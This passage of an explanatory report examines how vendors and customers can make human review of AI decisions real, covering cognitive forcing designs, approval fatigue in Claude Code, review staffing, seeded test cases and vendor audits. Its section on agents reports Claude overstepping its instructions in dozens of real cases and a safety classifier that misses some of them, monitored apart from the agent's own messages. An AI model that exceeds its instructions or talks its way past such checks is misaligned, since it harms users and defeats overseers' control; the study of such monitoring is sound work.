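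A vendor can combine these rules by holding for review all adverse outcomes, the favourable outcomes with the lowest confidence scores, and a small random sample of the rest. The sample also tests the threshold. If reviewers find errors as often in high-confidence cases as in low-confidence ones, the confidence score isn't a useful way to choose cases for review.

### Evidence or recommendation first

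Most products show the recommendation at the top of the screen, since that is what the customer paid for. This encourages reviewers to look mainly for reasons to agree. Designers have tried to prevent this with *cognitive forcing functions*, features that interrupt quick acceptance and make the reviewer think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation. Doctors, for example, take a "diagnostic time-out" before settling on a diagnosis.

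Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the idea on 199 people in the United States. Participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested a replacement for each meal, and it chose the right ingredient to remove in three-quarters of cases. Otherwise, it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing another.

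Each participant used two of several designs. Some designs showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, sometimes with a confidence figure. The forcing designs made people decide before seeing the suggestion and then let them revise, made them wait 30 seconds for it, or showed it only if they clicked a button. For comparison, some people worked without AI.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
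|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people using the forcing designs were more than three times as likely to be right, but still much less likely than people who had never seen a suggestion. Across all the meals, forcing gave no significant advantage over explanations. The averages imply that people using the forcing designs did slightly worse when the AI was right, at about 67 percent correct against 72. A vendor's choice depends on which error does more harm. Wrongly refusing surgery does far more harm than taking an unnecessary second look at a correct refusal, so forcing makes sense there even if average accuracy stays the same.

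The participants were members of the public doing a 15-minute task, and the experiment found no significant difference between the forcing designs, so vendors can't use it to choose among them. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with a task much closer to a consequential decision, in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

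#### Explanations that a reviewer can check

Many vendors offer explanations instead, because they don't slow users down. The evidence for them is mixed. Explanations can make people more willing to accept a wrong recommendation. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out independently.

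Vendors can apply this result by testing whether a reviewer can quickly check the software's explanation. Suppose an insurer's software recommends refusing a physiotherapy bill. If the screen shows "medical necessity: low", the reviewer has to assess the whole case to check this. If it shows that the policy covers 12 sessions and that the invoice on page 4 is for the thirteenth, she can check in seconds. In a review of about 50 papers on over-reliance, Microsoft (2024) likewise found that explanations designed for verification helped, as did first-person statements of uncertainty and the AI's criticism of its own answers.

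An easily checked explanation can still mislead by what it leaves out. A reviewer who opens the cited page 4 may never reach the letter on page 60 in which the insurer agreed to pay for six more sessions. The product could reduce this risk by listing the documents the recommendation doesn't cite, most recent first.

Some researchers have tried showing only part of an explanation, so that the user has to complete the reasoning. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this on 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected short texts, and found that partial explanations reduced over-reliance. However, *AI Watchdog* describes research in which partial solutions worked better than no explanation but worse than a complete solution. On that evidence, a claims desk would find it hard to justify hiding part of the reasoning, especially if a claimant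 later asks for all of it.

The strictest design for the physiotherapy bill would show the reviewer the bill, the policy and the correspondence, and reveal the recommendation only after she had entered her own answer. This would leave a record of what she thought before the software could influence her. But she would have to read each file in full, which would use up much of the time the insurer bought the software to save. The extra reading is more practical for refusals alone than for every claim.

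### What it takes to accept a recommendation

On many screens, accepting takes one click and rejecting opens a form. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, people who had to type a correction whenever they rejected a figure accepted more wrong ones, which suggests that the extra work discourages rejection. A vendor should make accepting and rejecting take about the same effort, for example by requiring a short written reason for both or for neither.

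Written reasons also help people who appeal, because they need to know what to argue against. But reviewers will soon start pasting in the same sentence. This is harder to do when they have to answer a specific question, such as which document supports the refusal, than when they fill in an empty box marked "reason". Buçinca and colleagues did not test written reasons or second reviewers, so their experiment provides no estimate of how many errors either would catch.

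A delay is cheaper to build. The product could keep the "confirm refusal" button inactive for 30 seconds after a reviewer opens the file. With that delay, Cigna's doctors would have needed at least 2,500 hours to sign 300,000 denials, which would have made signing them unread much less attractive. But the delay only sets a low minimum time for each case. It doesn't make a doctor read the file, and she may look at her phone until the button becomes active.

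Adding a second reviewer roughly doubles the cost of review. If two reviewers each catch half of the errors independently, together they catch three-quarters. But if both rely on the same faulty summary, the second may catch almost nothing that the first missed. To help keep the reviews independent, the product should hide the first reviewer's answer from the second. Customers will probably want to keep the second review for decisions such as refusing urgent care.

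All of these features make the product less pleasant to use. In the meals experiment, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and those who trusted or liked a system more tended to perform worse with it. A customer comparing two products in a demonstration is likely to prefer the one that is easier to use, so a vendor could limit these features to adverse decisions and show buyers how many additional errors they help catch.

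### Stopping and reversing

A reviewer who confirms a wrongful refusal on Monday may realise the mistake on Tuesday. If the product holds refusal letters for a day, she can withdraw the letter before the claimant sees it. But the hold also delays the letter by a day for everyone whose refusal was correct, and a day can be too long when someone is waiting for urgent treatment.

When a fault affects many cases at once, staff need the kind of stop control that Article 14 of the AI Act requires. In a benefits system, though, a button that halts everything could also halt payments. A control that blocks new refusals and deductions while existing payments continue would be safer. Reviewers should be able to use it themselves, because they are likely to be the first to notice that refusals have become strange.

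Reversing decisions requires records of how they were made. Suppose an office refuses 2,500 claims a month and a faulty update runs for two weeks before anyone notices. More than 1,100 people may have received an unreliable refusal. If the product stored the software version, settings and evidence behind each recommendation, the office can find these people and reconsider their claims. Otherwise it has to reread every claim or wait for people to appeal.

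### Three months of review work

Reviewers need to stay attentive months into the job. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for a three-month lecture period in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. The tutors read anonymised conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant alongside their teaching, and each gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. The researchers attended weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

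The tutors managed the workload and had enough freedom in how they did it. They found the work repetitive and "boring", didn't know whether their feedback changed anything, and felt cut off from the students. In week 9 the researchers made six changes:

- a filter for choosing which conversations to review
- a button to save a conversation for later
- an inbox where tutors received comments on their feedback
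- a page for sharing conversations with other tutors
- a way to send messages to students
- one revision of the assistant's instructions, based on the tutors' feedback so far

The filter and the sharing page were the most popular. In the questionnaires, seven of the eight tutors reported a greater sense of mastery than before the changes, and the eighth reported no difference. But all eight still doubted that their work had much effect, and seven felt either as connected to others as before or less connected. They had only about three weeks with the new interface, and eight people are too few for statistical tests. The study measured how the tutors experienced the work but not how many of the assistant's errors they caught.

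A vendor can't directly copy the most popular feature, the filter, which tutors used to find interesting conversations. If a claims reviewer picked only the interesting files, the dull ones would go out unread. The product could let her choose the order of her cases but not skip any. The inbox is easier to adapt, because the product can show a reviewer what happened after she overruled a refusal, and whether an appeal later changed a refusal she had confirmed.

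The study also found that the tutors had no agreed standard for a good answer, so they gave contradictory feedback, noticed it and asked for guidance. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can display a standard or help people discuss one, but someone with responsibility for the system has to decide what it is. At an insurer, management must define a wrongful refusal in writing before it asks reviewers to find any.

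### Agents and approval fatigue

An agent takes many steps to finish one job, so requiring approval for its output can mean asking the user dozens of questions. A *confirmation prompt* pauses the agent before a step, shows the user what it is about to do and waits for an answer. In *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), OpenAI applied its rule on high-stakes decisions to its own agent and told users not to automate investment transactions. To build such a rule into a product, the vendor has to decide which steps the agent should stop before.

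Anthropic chose frequent review for Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. By default, it asked the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published on 7 August 2026, puts the figure at 97 percent. Most commands are harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them, and the high rate alone doesn't show that people had stopped reading the prompts.

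Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an approval prompt with a plainly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This decline is *approval fatigue*, in which people pay less attention because they have had to approve too many things.

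Anthropic gave the same commands to a *classifier*, a second AI model that blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. It stopped 937 of the 1,053, or 89 percent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that the classifier had let through. Together, the two checks would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent, so adding tired human reviewers to the classifier would have gained about half a percentage point.

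The prompts also led people to turn off the protection. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users had either bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with every prompt disabled. A vendor that counted only the prompts its product could show would have overestimated how much review took place.

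Anthropic published these figures to justify making the classifier the default, which it did for most individual and team plans from 14 August. The company benefits when its agents run for longer, so independent replication would be useful. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had no stake in the outcome. A developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully, although the high rate of bypassing suggests that many don't. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. But users chose their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm, so the difference may have other causes.

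In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17 percent (about nine) of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

#### Fewer prompts in better places

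Claude Code's users rejected 39 percent of the plans it showed them for whole tasks, compared with 3 percent of individual prompts. Many may have disliked the approach without seeing any danger in it, so the 39 percent is not a rate of errors caught. Still, it shows that people will read and disagree when they are asked only occasionally, about something they care about.

Suppose the benefits office from the earlier example receives 400 letters a day and its agent takes five steps to deal with each. If the agent asks before every step, an official working seven hours gets 2,000 prompts and has less than 13 seconds for each. If it asks only before closing a claim or stopping a payment, and 40 of the letters call for one of these, she has more than ten minutes for each. She no longer sees the other steps, so the office has to accept that nobody will catch a misfiled letter at once, but she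 has time to find out whether the claimant really failed to send a bank statement.

Anthropic's classifier would not choose these 40 cases for her, because it looks for actions that destroy data, leak secrets or exceed what the user asked, and the office had asked its agent to deal with incomplete claims. The vendor or the office therefore has to write a fixed rule that the agent cannot close a claim, send a refusal or stop a payment without a person's approval. The software around the agent should enforce this rule, so that it applies even when the agent doesn't recognise that a step is serious.

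Where no fixed rule can describe the dangerous steps, a classifier can choose which ones to send to a person. Its designers must decide how cautious to make it. Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. The first stage alone blocked 8.5 percent of 10,000 real actions by the company's employees and missed 6.6 percent of the 52 overeager ones. Adding a second, more careful check of the flagged actions reduced the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4 percent, but the classifier then missed 17 percent of the overeager ones. Per 10,000 actions, the second check reduces interruptions from 850 to 40. A developer may prefer fewer interruptions, but an agency whose agent can cut off someone's income has good reason to tolerate more.

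The wording of the prompt also matters, because a question like "Close file 4471?" gives the official nothing to consider. The prompt could instead state that the claimant's payments will stop on Friday because no bank statement has arrived, and show the two letters received since the office asked for it, in case the statement is in one of them.

Reviewers should see the action and the evidence before the agent's own justification, if they see the justification at all. Anthropic hides Claude's messages from the classifier so that the agent cannot talk it into approving something, and found that the classifier did worse on overeager actions when it could read both those messages and the results of earlier steps. That was a test of software, but it supports this order for human reviewers too.

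Some users already place their own checks this way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets the classifier supervise all his coding but approves each step himself when the agent's work affects other teams.

### Documentation and training

A customer can't train reviewers on a product's weaknesses unless the vendor discloses them. Microsoft discloses them in transparency notes, which explain what a system can do, where it fails and how customers' choices affect the results. Amazon publishes similar documents called service cards. AWS's *Rekognition face matching*, the card for the October 2024 version of the product, tells customers to test the service on their own images for each use. The advice is sound, because a face matcher that works on passport photographs may do badly on footage from a ceiling camera. But a small police department may have nobody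 who can run such a test.

Microsoft's *Guidance for integration and responsible use of Face* warns that the people who use the output may never have worked with AI, which can lead to poor judgments and introduce unfair bias. It advises customers to find out where staff are likely to disagree with the system, then provide training and continuing support. For face recognition at building entrances, it suggests training the specialists who monitor the system separately from the staff on the ground, and regularly asking security and reception staff about the system's failures and their own frustrations. These suggestions come from research on letting employees into offices, where someone wrongly rejected can usually show the receptionist a badge. In police work, feedback may come too late, because a wrongly matched suspect may already be in a cell when someone asks the detective about the system's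 failures.

#### Article 13 of the AI Act

Documentation of this kind has been largely voluntary. Once Article 13 of the AI Act applies, the instructions for use that come with a high-risk system must include:

- the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, and known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks
- where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people
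- information that helps customers interpret the output
- the measures for human oversight under Article 14
- the computing resources and maintenance that the system needs
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret its logs

Reviewers can act directly on specific instructions. Suppose a vendor discloses that its claims tool makes errors on 3 percent of typed invoices and 12 percent of handwritten ones. The insurer can then send every handwritten invoice to a person and tell its reviewers to check the amounts first. It could not have worked out either step from a single accuracy figure of 95 percent.

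The law requires the vendor to state how much computing power the system needs, but doesn't expressly require it to state how many hours of human review the system needs. A vendor could include this estimate, because it has usually watched people use the product and knows roughly how long a proper check takes. Customers could then budget for review before they buy.

Article 26 requires customers to follow the vendor's instructions when using a high-risk system. If those instructions say that a claims specialist must read the medical file before confirming a refusal, a customer that skips this step may break the law as well as its contract. A vague instruction such as "ensure adequate human oversight" would give a regulator much less to enforce.

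A vendor can also abuse this power. Its instructions could require a thorough review of every case while its sales staff promise that the product will cut the claims department by 80 percent. If something went wrong, the vendor would point to the instructions, and the customer, and then its reviewers, would take the blame for a workload the vendor had helped create. A buyer can protect itself by asking the vendor to state in the sales proposal how much review time it assumes.

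### Staffing a review desk

Besides competent reviewers with access to the original records, a review desk needs a written standard for what counts as an error and someone senior to consult about hard cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes individual reviewers as one of at least three layers of oversight. They correct single outputs as they arise. Someone else has to look for patterns across many cases, such as falling accuracy or unequal treatment of groups, and have the power to get the system changed. The third layer is enforcing legal and contractual duties. In a small company one manager might do the second and third jobs, but the customer still has to plan time for them.

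The main cost is the reviewers' hours. In a hypothetical example, an insurer handles 10,000 claims a month with software that recommends paying or refusing each one. The software recommends refusal in 25 percent of cases, and 8 percent of its recommendations are wrong. A real review takes six minutes. If errors are equally common among refusals and approvals, the 800 wrong recommendations are 200 wrongful refusals and 600 wrongful approvals.

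| Plan | Cases reviewed | Hours a month | Errors that reach a reviewer | Errors that no reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 wrongful refusals and 600 wrongful approvals | None |
| Review refusals only | 2,500 | 250 | 200 wrongful refusals | 600 wrongful approvals |
| Review refusals and a random 300 approvals | 2,800 | 280 | 200 wrongful refusals and about 24 wrongful approvals | About 576 wrongful approvals |

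Reviewing only the refusals takes a quarter of the time, and a person still reviews every wrongly refused claim, but wrongful approvals go uncaught. The insurer might accept that for small claims, but not for large ones or where fraud is common. Reviewing the sample of 300 approvals would not recover much money. If the reviewers recognised every error in the sample, the insurer could estimate that between about 5 and 11 percent of approvals were wrong. It could also notice if the rate rose sharply.

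Reviewers may still miss errors in the cases they check. Suppose they catch 60 percent of errors when they have six minutes per case. Reviewing every case would then correct 480 errors, including 120 wrongful refusals. Reviewing only refusals would correct just those 120. If the insurer orders a review of every case but pays for only 250 hours, each case gets 90 seconds. If the catch rate then falls to 20 percent, reviewers correct 160 errors, including only 40 wrongful refusals. The insurer could say that a person checks every claim, but 80 more claimants a month would lose money they were owed than with six-minute reviews.

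Reviewers would miss some errors even in 1,000 hours of careful work, including any that depend on a document missing from the file. If the insurer has misread its own policy and built that misreading into both the software and the staff's training, staff will approve the software's wrong answers. Reviewers also won't hear from people who gave up because the claim form was too difficult.

If each full-time reviewer has about 110 hours a month for cases after leave, training, meetings and breaks, reviewing every case takes ten people and reviewing only the refusals takes three. Those three have 330 hours together, so they could also check the 300 approvals and still have 50 hours for appeals and difficult files.

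The plan also has to work when claims surge. If a storm doubles the number of claims, reviewing the refusals alone will take 500 hours, and managers will be tempted to rush the three reviewers. The vendor can make that harder by limiting how many refusals each reviewer can confirm in an hour and holding the rest in the queue, while approved claims continue to go out. People whose claims are in the queue would wait longer, so the insurer would need either extra trained staff on call or a deadline after which it paid small claims without further review.

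## Checking that customers' review is real

A limit on refusals per hour stops an insurer's reviewers from rushing, but it doesn't show whether they read the files. Between March 2025 and January 2026 the ICO talked to more than 30 employers about the software they used in recruitment. Its report, *Recruitment rewired*, says many of them were probably letting software make decisions alone.

### What nominal review looks like

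Most of the employers believed their software only supported decisions. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the same report, the software usually scored each candidate's suitability, and a hiring manager looked at the scores on a dashboard and chose by hand who went through to the next stage. But employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too much on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the answers of low-scoring candidates.

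In the ICO's case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all the scores. She reads the green candidates' answers and perhaps some of the amber ones, but only glances at the red candidates before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked on each one. The employer might honestly describe this process as human review, because a person had reviewed every candidate it interviewed.

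The ICO's *Key findings* reports that speed and human involvement conflicted most when employers rejected people. It gives the example of a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. Spending three minutes on each application would take 500 hours. In *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper considers meaningful review of every candidate a high bar. It expects many employers to accept instead that they automate decisions, and to offer the safeguards UK law requires. An employer that did so could satisfy the ICO and still breach Anthropic's or OpenAI's terms, which require human review of rejections whatever safeguards the employer offers afterwards.

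The employers who gave evidence to the ICO volunteered, and employers willing to talk to a regulator may be more careful than the rest. The ICO did not audit them or examine what happened to candidates, so it can't say how many good applicants were rejected. It cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 percent of 1,000 British HR and recruitment staff said they automated rejections entirely.

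Other surveys are more reassuring. The ICO's draft impact assessment for its new guidance, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites government research in which 84 percent of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, 67 percent reported significant checking, and only 2 percent reported no oversight. These answers cover every use of AI, including harmless ones, and the employers with the red, amber and green scores could have given the same answers in good faith.

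The assessment also reports that in 2024 only 1 percent of UK businesses handling digital personal data, and 10 percent of large firms, said they used automated decision-making. The ICO infers that true automation is rare because many systems keep some human involvement. Its own recruitment findings give reason to doubt this, since most of those employers had also classified their tools as decision support.

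### What the usual figures hide

A customer that wants better evidence than its own opinion can start with figures its software already records. The easiest to use is the time a reviewer spends on each case. Very short times, such as the 1.2 seconds reported at Cigna, are strong evidence that nobody is reading the cases, but long times prove little because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

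Average times can also hide the pattern the ICO found. A recruiter who spends five minutes on each of 100 green candidates and three seconds on each of 400 red ones averages just over a minute per candidate. Her employer should calculate the average separately for each colour. It should also ask reviewers about fast decisions before accusing them of carelessness, because someone who reads ten paper files and then enters all ten decisions together will seem from the log to have rushed.

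Managers most often want the *override rate*, the share of recommendations that reviewers change, but it is the least informative figure about the quality of review. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. Three reviewers who each override 50 of the 1,000 all have a rate of 5 percent, even if they caught different numbers of the errors.

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right recommendations reversed | Errors afterwards |
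|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Finds every error | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks 50 cases at random | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 | About 95 |
| Misses every error | 0 | 50 | 100 |

The first reviewer is excellent, but the other two are worse than having no reviewer. A manager who sees only the rate cannot tell them apart, and a target of 5 percent would encourage reviewers to pick cases to reverse just to meet it. If the rate falls from 5 percent to 1 percent after an update, the software may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped checking.

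The customer can also have a senior colleague decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the recommendation or the reviewer's decision. For each reviewer, the sample could be 300 recommendations chosen at random from those the reviewer left unchanged. The colleague should find no missed errors for the excellent reviewer and about 16 for the one who missed every error.

This works only if the colleague's answers are better than the reviewer's, so some customers may prefer to measure how often two independent reviewers agree. Agreement is easy to get when nearly every answer is the same. Two reviewers who each confirm 95 percent of cases at random will agree 90.5 percent of the time by chance (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). Statisticians correct for this with *Cohen's kappa*, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could be:

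κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two agree on 92 percent of cases, kappa is only 0.16, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If they agree on 98 percent, kappa is 0.79. Even perfect agreement doesn't show that they are right, since both may make the same mistake.

Appeals bring in someone with a reason to find the mistake, but their results depend heavily on who appeals. Suppose two insurers each refuse 1,000 claims. At the first, 10 people appeal and 9 win, while at the second, 200 appeal and 60 win. The first insurer loses 90 percent of its appeals and the second loses 30 percent, but these figures don't show which wrongly refused more claims. More people may have appealed at the second because it told them clearly how to do so.

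In recruitment, appeals may reveal even less. The ICO found that many employers had procedures for contesting decisions, but their privacy information did not properly tell candidates that software was making decisions about them. A customer can learn more from the appeals it does receive by checking whether the fact that decided the appeal was already in the file, which would mean the reviewer missed it.

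### Planting errors in the queue

A *seeded case* is a test case with a known error that the customer puts among the real ones to see whether reviewers catch it. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands in Claude Code worked this way. Because the customer knows the right answer, it can directly measure how often reviewers catch errors, for which the other figures are only indirect evidence.

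Suppose the insurer from the staffing example plants 60 wrongful refusals over a month, and its reviewers catch 42, or 70 percent. Another 60 cases would probably give a slightly different rate. The standard error is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 60, or about 6 percentage points, and a 95 percent interval extends roughly two standard errors each way. The Wilson method, which suits small samples better, gives an interval of about 57 to 80 percent.

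That insurer's software wrongly refuses 200 claims a month. If its reviewers catch 70 percent of them, 60 customers a month still lose money they are owed, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 86. Given that evidence, the insurer should not call its review a reliable safeguard. It should first read the 18 missed cases to see what they have in common. It can then send claims involving a particular policy clause to a specialist if most of the misses depended on that clause, or shorten shifts if most came late in the day. Until a new test gives a better result, a second person should check the refusals that would do the most harm.

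The insurer also needs to decide before it runs the test what result is good enough, or managers will be tempted to accept whatever they get. If it wants to be confident that reviewers catch at least 70 percent, they would have to catch 49 of the 60, not just 42, because the lower end of the interval has to reach 70 percent.

The insurer needs about 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m² cases, where p is the expected catch rate and m is the estimate's margin of error. Halving the margin therefore takes four times as many cases.

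| Margin around a 70 percent catch rate | Seeded cases needed | Time at 60 cases a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points either way | 81 | Under two months |
| 5 points either way | 323 | Between five and six months |
| 3 points either way | 897 | About 15 months |

For most customers 323 is a sensible goal, since the software and the staff may both change within 15 months. Smaller samples can still reveal large differences between reviewers. If three reviewers get 20 cases each and catch 19, 15 and 8, the confidence intervals for the best (76 to 99 percent) and the worst (22 to 61 percent) don't overlap. The insurer would know that one reviewer needs help, though not exactly how much.

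#### Choosing the errors

The score depends on which errors the customer plants. Beck and colleagues found that people caught 82 percent of spelling errors and 31 percent of broken definitions. At those rates, a test with 45 spelling errors and 15 broken definitions would produce about 42 catches out of 60, or 70 percent. With the numbers reversed, the same people would catch about 26, or 44 percent. Customers should plant copies of errors their own software has made, including those found through appeals, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. The test would still leave out errors nobody has noticed.

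The test also needs cases in which the recommendation is right, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects every recommendation would score 100 percent. Suppose the insurer's reviewers also reverse 10 percent of correct refusals. Of the 2,500 refusals a month, 2,300 are correct, so the reviewers would wrongly reverse 230 and rightly reverse 140 of the other 200. Claimants wouldn't complain about the wrong reversals, but the insurer might conclude that its reviewers were guessing.

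Employers can test for the ICO's red, amber and green problem by planting a strong application with a red score and checking whether any reviewer opens it. Timing data might suggest the same problem, but a manager would find it harder to explain away a strong application that nobody opened.

#### Keeping tests away from real people

Nobody should plant an error in a live claim, because a missed error would become a real refusal. The customer can build test cases from invented people, or from closed files after removing names and changing identifying details. Each test case needs a mark that reviewers can't see but that the systems for letters, payments and credit reports can detect. Those systems must block anything with the mark, and someone should confirm every day that no test case has been sent outside the organization. The customer must also exclude test cases from its statistics and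 from any data used to train the software.

Test cases take time away from real ones. Sixty cases a month at six minutes each take six hours, so the insurer should give reviewers that much extra time to keep claimants from waiting longer. It should also tell staff that it runs such tests, without saying when. If it punishes people for each miss, they will start looking for cases that seem artificial. A good reviewer may phone a claimant to check a fact, so each invented claimant needs a number that someone on the testing team will answer.

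### What a vendor can see

A vendor has a weaker view of all this than its customer, and how weak depends on what it sells.

| What the vendor supplies | What it can usually observe | What it usually can't |
|---|---|---|
| A complete application that it hosts | When reviewers open files, which documents they view, how fast they decide, and bulk approvals | Paper files, telephone calls, and decisions made in other software |
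| A model that customers reach over the internet (an API) | The volume and timing of requests, the customer's instructions to the model, and the model's requests to use other software | What the customer's staff do with the output, and any data the vendor has agreed not to keep |
| A model sold through a reseller | Some usage data, depending on the contract | Often, who the reseller's clients are and what they decide |
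| Model weights to download | Nothing after the download | How anyone uses the model |

A vendor can occasionally see directly from API traffic that no one is reviewing the model's output. A customer's instructions might say that the model's answer will go straight to the applicant. Or an agent might ask the customer's software to send a refusal letter and receive confirmation a fifth of a second later, too soon for anyone to have approved it. A ten-minute delay would be much weaker evidence that someone had reviewed the letter, since it could have been waiting in a queue.

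More often, the vendor can't tell from the traffic whether anyone is reviewing the output. If an employer sends 10,000 CVs for scoring and receives 10,000 scores, the requests look the same whether recruiters read every CV or only the top 200. But the vendor of a hosted application can count how many low-scoring CVs anyone opened and show the employer that figure on a dashboard. The ICO expects developers of recruitment tools to review the tools' design and marketing with human involvement in mind, and suggests that they may need to produce new guidance for customers. Such a dashboard would be a practical way to act on this.

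### Ways of checking a customer

A vendor that can't see the review has to ask about it, inspect it, pay someone else to inspect it, or look for signs of misuse in its own data.

Under *self-certification*, the customer signs a statement that it complies. The main weakness is honest error, since most of the employers in the ICO's findings believed they had meaningful human involvement and would have signed. A vendor can get more useful answers by asking for facts. Salesforce (2025), a business software company, requires that a human make the final decision in any automated process with legal or similar effects, and take account of factors beyond the software's recommendation. To certify compliance with that rule, a customer could be asked what those other factors are and what share of refused applications someone opened. A customer could still lie, but the vendor might later check its answers.

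A *contractual audit right* lets the vendor inspect the customer's records and interview its reviewers. This can establish far more, including whether the reviewers have time to do the job. But the vendor has a financial interest in keeping the customer, and knowing how closely the customer follows its scores could hurt the vendor if affected people sue. A third-party auditor has less reason to protect the vendor, though one the customer chooses and pays may want to be hired again.

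Whoever does the audit must look at the customer. In 2024 the ICO audited developers and providers of recruitment tools and made almost 300 recommendations, according to its *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026). It found faults such as filters that let recruiters exclude candidates by protected characteristics. It also noted that many providers had not designed or marketed their tools to make decisions. The ICO later talked to employers, and only then found evidence that some were using the tools to make decisions.

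Automated misuse detection is the only one of these methods that a vendor can apply cheaply to all its customers. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* reproduces a clause in which Anthropic tells customers that its Safeguards Team will use detection and monitoring to enforce its usage policy. But detection can produce many false alarms. Suppose 500 of a vendor's 10,000 customers skip review, and a detector flags 60 percent of them along with 3 percent of the others. It flags 300 customers correctly and 285 wrongly, so almost half of its flags are wrong.

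A false accusation can harm the customer. In April 2026 Anthropic cut off Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, leaving about 60 employees without Claude. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that Anthropic's message didn't specify which rule Belo was accused of breaking and offered only an online form for appeals. An AI-generated summary in the incident database behind the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) attributes the suspension to a mistake by automated safeguards.

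| Method | Privacy objection | Cost objection |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | Slight, if the customer reports only totals | Cheap, but a small customer may not collect the figures |
| Vendor audit | The vendor may see applicants' or patients' files | Staff time for both sides at every customer |
| Third-party audit | One more organisation sees the files, though it can give the vendor only its conclusions | Fees that a small customer may be unable to afford |
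| Automated detection | The vendor has to analyse, and perhaps keep, sensitive requests | Low for each customer, but people must investigate the flags |

Audits cost too much to use routinely on every customer. If one costs $8,000, auditing 2,000 customers a year would cost $16 million. Auditing a random 5 percent would cost $800,000, but each customer would then be audited only once every 20 years on average. The vendor should concentrate on large customers, those making the most harmful decisions, and those whose data look suspicious. It should also choose a few customers at random, so that none can be sure of avoiding an audit.

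Seeded tests could remove much of the privacy objection, because the claimants in them are invented. A vendor that hosts the application could, with each customer's agreement, plant the same cases at many customers and compare the results. It would learn how well the reviewers perform without opening a real file. Customers will resist if they can lose access over a poor score, so the vendor might let them use the first round of results privately to improve.

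### From a warning to suspension

Since most signs of missing review are ambiguous, a vendor should start with a question and increase the pressure as the evidence improves. For a vendor that hosts a claims application, the steps might be:

1. Show the customer the pattern, such as 4,000 refusals confirmed in under three seconds each, and ask for an explanation within ten working days.
2. If the explanation is unconvincing, send a written warning that names the clause and sets a date for putting things right.
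3. Require a seeded test or an audit, and a plan to correct what it finds.
4. If the customer misses the date, switch off bulk approval and hold every refusal until a reviewer has opened the file. Payments continue.
5. Suspend the use of the product for claims, but leave unrelated uses running.
6. End the contract if the breach was deliberate or continues.

A vendor that supplies only the model may be unable to carry out the fourth step, because it doesn't control the application's buttons. It would have to ask the company that built the application to do it.

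Some cases justify skipping steps. If an insurer's software is refusing urgent care and nobody is reading the files, the vendor should hold the refusals on the first day and investigate afterwards. Holding refusals harms patients only if the insurer treats a held claim as unpaid, so the contract should say that care continues while a claim is held. The customer also needs a quick way to reach a person at the vendor who can explain the accusation and reverse it, which Belo, by this account, did not have.

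None of these steps helps people whom the customer has already refused. A vendor should therefore restore full access only if the customer reviews its earlier adverse decisions again. This is expensive, and some customers will prefer to change vendors. If they do, the original vendor's logs may still be the only list of who was affected, so the vendor should keep them long enough for a regulator or court to ask for them, as far as the contract and privacy law allow.

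### Who has enforced the requirement

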